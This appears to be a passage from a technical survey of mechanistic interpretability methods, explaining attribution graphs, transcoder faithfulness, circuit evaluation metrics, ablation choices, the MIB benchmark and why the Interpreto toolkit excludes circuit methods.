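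Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how a change at that layer and token position reaches the input of $t$, along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. Edges can also start from the prompt's tokens and from error nodes, which have no incoming edges, and they can end at the output's logits.

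The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold is applied. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.8 from a "Texas" feature (activation 3 times weight 0.6), 1.0 from a feature that promotes capital cities, and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.2. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active with a value of 3.2. The eighth of its input that comes from the error node is unexplained.

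**Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total coming into the same node. If $A$ now stands for the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if the "Texas" feature supplies half the input to the "Austin" feature, and "Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the logit, that path carries 20% of the influence on the logit. The default pruning settings typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features rather than errors. One pruned graph for an acronym prompt had 55 nodes and a completeness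 score of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes would have raised the score to 0.87.

**Grouping features.** In another acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers combine the features into one "supernode". They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried handled every case.

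These judgements can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by plotting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can plot a feature about legal language over every possible input.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers test it on the original model. They change the activation of a feature or supernode and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for generating these graphs on open-weight models, and said the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

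### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

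The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. These branches met at features that promote "Austin". In the other, direct edges ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the capital-promoting features largely unaffected, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital-promoting features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

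In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other feature substitutions also worked, though those that did not involve a US state required a stronger intervention.

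A concept method could have found a "Texas" feature at one layer, and steering it towards "California" might well have produced "Sacramento". The graph also shows that "Dallas" activates "Texas", that the request for a capital arrives by a separate branch, and that there may be a third route that bypasses "Texas".

Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so in that range the direct effects on other features must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

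*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the paper says that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, not counting further tests. But a safety auditor who finds nothing alarming in a graph has learned very little, because the important computation could easily be in the part the method misses.

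### Errors and missing attention

One reason for the failures is that the transcoder doesn't reproduce everything. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* defines the error as the part of an activation that the features don't reconstruct. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Errors can dominate on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

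Error nodes at least show how much is missing from the graph, which a list of labelled concepts usually does not. Larger transcoders leave less unexplained, and cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones. On one prompt, researchers could trace 61% of the influence back to the input, rather than to an error node, with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders.

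The graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did, and larger transcoders would not fix this. In the "Aunt Sally" induction example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the central step in an induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this omission might be a step backwards from earlier methods.

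The Mary and John task would presumably have the same problem. The S-inhibition heads work mostly by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention would show "Mary" moving to the last position but not why it was "Mary" rather than "John". Such a graph would also omit the signal from the layer-7 head to the layer-9 head in the previous section's invented pair of models, which is what made the selecting model different.

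In principle, attention can also be explained in terms of features. The score that a head gives to an earlier token is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. This is difficult in practice because there are so many pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, every head has 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also act together, so studying them one at a time could be misleading. For now, Ameisen and colleagues investigate such cases by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found three features that respond to the correct option and confirmed by intervention that these matter, but they could only guess at how attention uses them.

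Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered therefore requires knowing what suppressed those default features. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so although the method can trace a single prompt, it sometimes needs a contrastive pair.

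Each graph also covers only one prompt. The fixed part of each connection could in theory describe the model's behaviour on all prompts, but with millions of features, many pairs are strongly connected yet never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many made no sense. Most connections became interpretable when they considered only features active on addition problems, but the resulting circuit, like ACDC's, covers only a narrow set of inputs.

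### The right output by the wrong method

A transcoder could also reproduce a layer's output perfectly while computing it differently. Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this problem is new because SAE features only describe what activations contain, so any readable set of features that rebuilds the activations is a legitimate description. Transcoder features are meant to describe how a layer computes its output, and they can misrepresent that computation even when they are readable and give the right answers on the training data.

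He illustrates this with a layer that calculates absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two features. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognised this input and produced all three ones together. The original layer processes that input like any other, but training the transcoder rewards sparsity, and using one feature is sparser than using three.

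Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This removed the false feature in the toy example, though he describes the work as very preliminary. He also notes that the problem is limited, because each transcoder imitates only one step of the model and must give the right result before the next step begins.

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because it can use an early layer's features to predict a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared in February 2026, argues that training pushes it to use this freedom. The argument starts from a toy model that computes

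$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b) \;\mathrm{AND}\; (c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer works out the XORs and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting circuit has one step where the model has two. Per-layer transcoders also matched the outputs, but they kept both steps.

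The incentive comes from the penalty for active features, which depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature does work that the model actually spreads over several layers.

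There is some evidence that this happens in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had roughly equal numbers throughout. The two types of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, but the per-layer graph also included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting such features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised.

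Critics replied that the toy problem can be solved in one step, so it may not matter which method the transcoder uses. They also argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the argument, answered that the real circuit has two steps and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task. He added that two circuits can give the same answers on every input and still work differently, as the selecting and cancelling models do. This difference matters to an engineer who plans to remove or edit a layer, but not to someone who only wants to predict answers.

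The evidence from language models is weaker than the toy example because nobody knows the true circuits. The per-layer transcoders might instead be wrong, showing a step that the model doesn't perform. One proposed remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately, which would raise the penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 to 9. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

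The bias tends to hide intermediate steps, so it casts little doubt on the "Texas" step, which appeared in the graph anyway and passed the substitution test. The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful. They may show a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the transcoder may have skipped a step that the model performs.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested more generally how well the graphs match the original model. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, and more trustworthy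 about nearby features than about long chains.

### Tracing where a probe's concept comes from

An attribution graph usually explains a logit, but the same calculation works for any quantity that is a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries. A linear probe's score is such a quantity. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use this to connect the two levels of explanation. In their method, concept-targeted attribution, the graph ends at

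$$S(x_\ell) = \theta^\top x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\theta$ is the direction that the probe has learned for a concept. The result shows which features and connections made the concept detectable on a particular prompt.

This is useful when a model represents something that does not appear in its next token. For example, if a harassment report quotes an insult, the model might continue with the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" explains why the model produced that word, but not how it came to represent the quoted text as toxic.

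Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. Then they ablated the features found only in the probe graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. The table gives the results for two of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
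|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, a large part of the computation behind the probe's score is separate from the computation behind the next token. But Palit and colleagues overstate this separation when they conclude that the two circuits do not overlap causally. For both toxicity and truthfulness, ablating the shared features reduced the probe's score more than ablating those found only in the probe's graph, and the difference was especially large for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, ablating the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph left the score unchanged.

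The graphs may be more useful for what they reveal about the probes. The researchers paired their toxicity examples to try to separate toxic intent from offensive words, but the two most informative features were both in the first layer. One responded to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the kind of text rather than its sentiment.

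For reasoning, one feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts but in no graphs of simple recall prompts. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which happened to be common in the reasoning questions. An accurate probe can therefore rely on a quirk of its training examples, and tracing its score upstream is a good way to check whether it does. But the method has the same weaknesses as the transcoder it uses, so it can miss whatever the transcoder leaves out.

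### What still separates concepts from circuits

Concepts and circuits are compatible, since a concept can be part of a circuit or the thing a circuit explains. The choice of unit doesn't distinguish the two approaches either, because circuits can be built from different kinds of unit. Ameisen and colleagues note that their procedure would also work with per-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be small when their nodes are neurons, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looks for readable circuits in models with few active connections between their parts.

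Concept-based and circuit explanations still differ in what they explain. For a feature that represents a repeated name, a concept-based explanation consists of the claim that the activations contain the pattern, and perhaps that the output depends on it. A circuit explanation also includes the claim that particular parts produced the pattern and particular later parts used it. Steering or ablating the feature tests whether the output depends on it, but testing the circuit also requires intervening on the connections.

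To produce a circuit, a toolkit that extracts features from one layer, as Interpreto does, would therefore need features or components in at least two places and a way to measure how one affects the other. Better labels or more features from the same layer would not be enough.

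## How a claimed circuit is tested

A discovery algorithm such as EAP will rank a model's edges for any set of prompts, whether or not the top edges explain anything, so researchers need to test the resulting circuit separately. Wang and colleagues applied three tests, which they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality, to their Mary and John circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

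Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the intact model, and $F(C)$ the average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. The circuit is faithful if the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose heads P and Q can each copy "Mary" to the last position, and the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. P alone is then a perfectly faithful circuit. But if an engineer deletes P, expecting the behaviour to disappear, the model will still output "Mary".

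To catch this, Wang and colleagues required that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage. A circuit is complete if, for every set $K$ of its components,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher has also ablated $K$. It is minimal if every component $v$ earns its place, meaning that for some set $K$ of the other components

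$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of backups. In a circuit made of P and Q, removing P alone changes nothing, and neither does removing Q alone, so a simpler test would reject both. Once Q is gone, removing P lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

The table adds a head R that does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst completeness gap | Lowest minimality score | Verdict |
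|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 | Incomplete |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 3 | Passes all three |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not minimal |

Completeness is the hardest to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually couldn't interpret them. The best-known circuit in the field is therefore incomplete by the strict definition. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

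Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was a worse circuit, because when they removed whole classes of heads, it lost far more of its performance than the model did.

Like a single state, a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour, necessary for it, or both. Head P is sufficient but not necessary. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

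### Testing what a part does

These tests would give the same results if someone swapped the labels "induction head" and "duplicate token head", because the formulas use only the list of components. To test a claim about a component's role, a researcher has to replace its activation with one from another input, chosen so that the claim predicts the effect.

Suppose someone claims that certain features in a model represent the carried one when it adds 17 and 25. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests such a claim by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent if the claim is right. The sum 18 + 36 also carries a one, so the model should still answer 42 when the features take their values from that sum. If the answer changes, the features contain something else that the model uses.

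The full method tests a whole hypothesis at once, making replacements both inside and outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call it rigorous but often intractable. The method treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

An interchange intervention tests for a specific change instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, illustrate it with the same sum. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for addition that has a variable for the carry. In 30 + 47 nothing is carried, and if the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry set to 0, it gives 32. The researcher then copies the features' values from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also answers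 32, that supports the claim. Over a set $D$ of such pairs, the score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\, \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b) \,\bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the sum being computed, and $c$ is the sum that supplies the replacement values. $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm with its variable $X$ replaced, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network with its features $\Pi$ replaced, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree.

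Wang and colleagues had reasoned similarly about the heads that detect the second "John", suspecting that they pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name. To test this, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads, which read from the detecting heads. Outputs that indicated a different position had at least 88% of that effect. These results support the label much better than the heads' attention patterns do.

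Both methods need a starting hypothesis, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and whether to leave the circuit's components intact at every token position or only where they are supposed to matter. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination.

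Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary and John circuit. The original 87% came from replacing heads' outputs with their averages, except for the circuit's own heads at specific positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, and so did ignoring positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and others gave scores below 0%, which means it favours the wrong name. Miller and colleagues think that ablating edges at specific positions best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, and the median score for this version was well above 100%.

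The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure in their case too. This also hid a lot of variation, since the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

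Another published circuit describes how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, because those activations favoured the other sport. With averages it did dramatically better. (The researchers who found that circuit only wanted to locate where the recall happens, so this doesn't refute them.)

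Miller and colleagues argue that no single type of ablation gives a circuit's true score. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program to report what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can omit it. Conmy and colleagues had compared circuits found by replacing activations with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation, which made their algorithms appear to make mistakes. With a matching reference, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

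Miller and colleagues show that a comparison between discovery methods may mostly measure which method's ablation happens to match the reference. Seth and colleagues cite this work for a stronger claim, that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, but Miller and colleagues don't report a reversal.

Researchers have since proposed several remedies. Seth and colleagues' library CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics and matched baselines instead of a single score. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 metric that always lies between 0 and 1, so near-zero denominators can no longer produce absurd values. They also recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and checking whether its effects survive a paraphrase of the prompts. Researchers who take these precautions still have to choose an ablation, and Miller and colleagues advise treating that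 choice as part of the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who only wants to explain the choice between "Mary" and "John".

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on the ablation, more than one circuit might pass. Méloux and colleagues looked for every passing explanation in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained multilayer perceptrons with two inputs to compute logic gates such as XOR. One can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways, for example as

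$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The two formulas always agree on the output but calculate different things along the way, so it seems reasonable to expect that a given network uses one or the other.

The researchers searched from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran each part of a network on its own, kept the parts that always gave the right output, and looked for every consistent way to interpret the neurons in those parts as logic gates. In the second, they started with candidate formulas and searched for groups of neurons that matched each intermediate gate with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

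A circuit-first search of one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. An algorithm-first search, which tried only two formulas, found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

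Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, also had many valid circuits. The search could cover only its last few layers, but those alone contained 3,209.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for the circuits in this report. Part of a network qualified as a circuit if it gave the right output, even if it was not complete in the sense of Wang and colleagues. A completeness test would presumably have eliminated many of the 85, just as it eliminates head P on its own. Networks that had to compute several gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. However, larger networks had more explanations, and a language model is vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might not carry over to language models, but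 say that anyone who thinks it doesn't should show why it would disappear.

They also give the obvious reply to their own result, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. They cite an earlier dispute over distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of an activation corresponding to a chosen variable. Critics had argued that its interventions can work through normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predicted and controlled behaviour.

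I would accept this reply for some purposes... 

but not for others. An engineer who wants a smaller model needs one circuit that is enough by itself, and it does no harm if 84 others would have worked. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know every route by which the model can produce it, and for that purpose a circuit that merely passes the faithfulness test can be badly misleading. Two explanations can also agree on every intervention that anyone has tried and still disagree about the next one.

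### A benchmark for both levels

MIB has separate tracks for the two levels of explanation. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding "causal variables", meaning concepts that the model represents at some layer and uses. Mueller and colleagues chose the language models GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The second track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

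For circuits, faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Each discovery method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that no single threshold decides the result. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

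$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the method finds components that help the model give the right answer. A low CMD (circuit–model distance) means that its circuits behave like the model, including where the model works against the right answer.

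EAP-IG did best on average. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Surprisingly, patching every edge individually was not always better than estimating the effects from gradients. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, individual patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because individual patching is so slow. They also suggest that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

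The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, a method that scores whole components had a CPR of 1.87, well above the 1.05 of EAP-IG. Its CMD was 0.33, which is worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG. (An average of 1.87 can't lie within 0.33 of 1, so the two figures must come from different circuits, presumably because the method selects components differently for each score.)

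In the second track, a method must find the part of an activation that corresponds to a given variable, and the benchmark tests the match with interchange interventions. The table shows the accuracy for three of the variables, in per cent, averaged across layers.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option, colour questions (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carried one (Llama-3.1) |
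|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable (distributed alignment search) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

SAE features were generally no better than the plain entries of the activation vector, which need no training. This fits the poor steering results for SAEs in *AxBench*. The comparison with distributed alignment search is less informative because that method trains its directions on the score that the benchmark reports. But the SAE features also benefited from this kind of training, which the researchers used to select which features to swap. People mostly use SAEs to discover concepts they had not thought of, which this track does not test.

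None of the methods found good evidence for the carried one. The models may not add numbers that way, or they may represent the carry in a form these methods miss. The benchmark did help separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small. The best match among assignments of whole heads put the position of the repeated name in three of the four heads and the name itself in the other.

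*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains from a follow-up competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of four existing methods raised CPR on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others, and achieved some of the best CMD scores. But its CMD on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09. A fourth team improved on the causal-variable results by dividing up the activation in non-linear ways. Méloux and colleagues give some reason for caution about this result, because a more flexible method has more ways to find a match.

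### Why the scores for concepts and circuits don't compare

Concept-based methods have their own tests, including reconstruction error, sparsity, stability and whether the concepts help a reader predict the model. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework of five dimensions, with different measurements for each kind of method. For SAEs and circuits, their recommendations are roughly these:

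| Dimension | SAE features | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of ablating features? | Do edge or component scores match the effects of patching them? |
| Completeness | How well do the features rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions? | How much of the behaviour does the circuit recover, and on how many inputs? |
| Stability | Does training from another random start give the same features? | Does the circuit survive new settings, random seeds and paraphrases? |
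| Causal validity | Are the features necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific, and does it pass interchange tests? |
| Human interpretability | Do people and models agree on the descriptions? | Can people describe the circuit, and how much does it explain for its size? |

The shared names can be misleading. "Completeness" here means how much an explanation accounts for, whereas Wang and colleagues used the word for matching the model under further damage. One measure of it for SAEs is loss recovery:

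$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 when a researcher ablates one layer's activations, and 3.5 when the researcher replaces them with an SAE's reconstruction. Loss recovery is then $(3.5 - 8.0)/(3.0 - 8.0) = 0.9$. The formula has the same form as MIB's faithfulness score, but this 0.9 can't be compared directly with a circuit's faithfulness of 0.87. The SAE only had to approximate the activations at one layer while every other component ran as usual, whereas the circuit had to produce the behaviour with most of the model ablated. The 0.9 also covers whatever text the researcher tested, while the 0.87 might cover a single kind of sentence.

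Size doesn't provide a common scale either. An SAE can score higher by using more features and a circuit by including more edges, but there is no way to convert a number of features into an equivalent number of edges. Stability is also a poor basis for comparison. EAP has no random starting point, so it gives the same circuit every time it runs on the same prompts, whereas two SAEs trained from different starting points may share fewer than half their features. EAP's consistency is little evidence that its explanation is closer to the truth, because a method can repeat the same mistake every time.

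A fair comparison would need a task that both kinds of explanation can help with. One measure in the framework, debugging utility, would suit this:

Three groups of engineers could try to repair the same fault, one given labelled concepts, one a circuit, and one no explanation. Their results could be compared directly, though they might well depend on the fault. A list of concepts may be all the engineers need to repair a classifier that relies on gender. The circuit should help more if either of two heads can compensate for the loss of the other, as with P and Q, provided that it includes both.

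## Which software toolkits include circuits

People who want to explain a model rarely program the methods themselves, so what they can learn depends partly on which libraries they can install. The Interpreto library offers input attribution and concept-based explanations. Poché and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they "do not plan to include circuit-level [mechanistic interpretability] methods" in it.

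Poché and colleagues kept this exclusion in the 2026 version of the paper, published in July in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. They also ruled out data attribution, which traces an output back to training examples, and feature visualisation, which generates inputs that activate part of the model as strongly as possible. They wrote that the library "will remain centered on HuggingFace model workflows". Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models, and its software is a common way to load them.

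### What the exclusion does and does not explain

Neither version gives a reason specific to circuits. In the first, Poché and colleagues wrote that some of the library's gaps are deliberate and others are due to limited time. The 2026 version sorts the missing parts into three lists. Supervised concepts and additional metrics are in development, vision models come later, and circuits are "Out of scope", so they were left out deliberately.

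The remark about Hugging Face would be a weak reason for excluding circuits, though a reader might take it for the reason because both appear in the same sentence. Interpreto extracts activations from Hugging Face models with the NNsight library, which can also overwrite them. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which builds attribution graphs, can run on NNsight too. Interpreto therefore already has the access to a model's internals that circuit methods need, and lacks only the analysis on top of it.

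The intended user is a more plausible reason for leaving out circuits, though this is an inference. Poché and colleagues want to make research methods easier to adopt, and they describe existing mechanistic interpretability libraries as aimed at researchers in that field. Their example user is a practitioner whose emotion classifier makes mistakes. Input attributions look plausible but don't reveal the fault. Concepts suggest that the classifier doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the practitioner then discovers that two data sources number the classes differently. The practitioner can fix this mismatch without knowing which attention heads are involved.

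Poché and colleagues consider their own concept analysis part of mechanistic interpretability, so leaving out circuits doesn't mean they reject the field.

Poché and colleagues plan a feature that would come close to circuit analysis. It would connect the library's two halves, so that a user could score how much each input token contributed to a concept. In the Mary and John sentence, this might show that a concept for repeated names depends on both occurrences of "John", but it would not show which attention heads compared them.

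### Building a circuit and finding one

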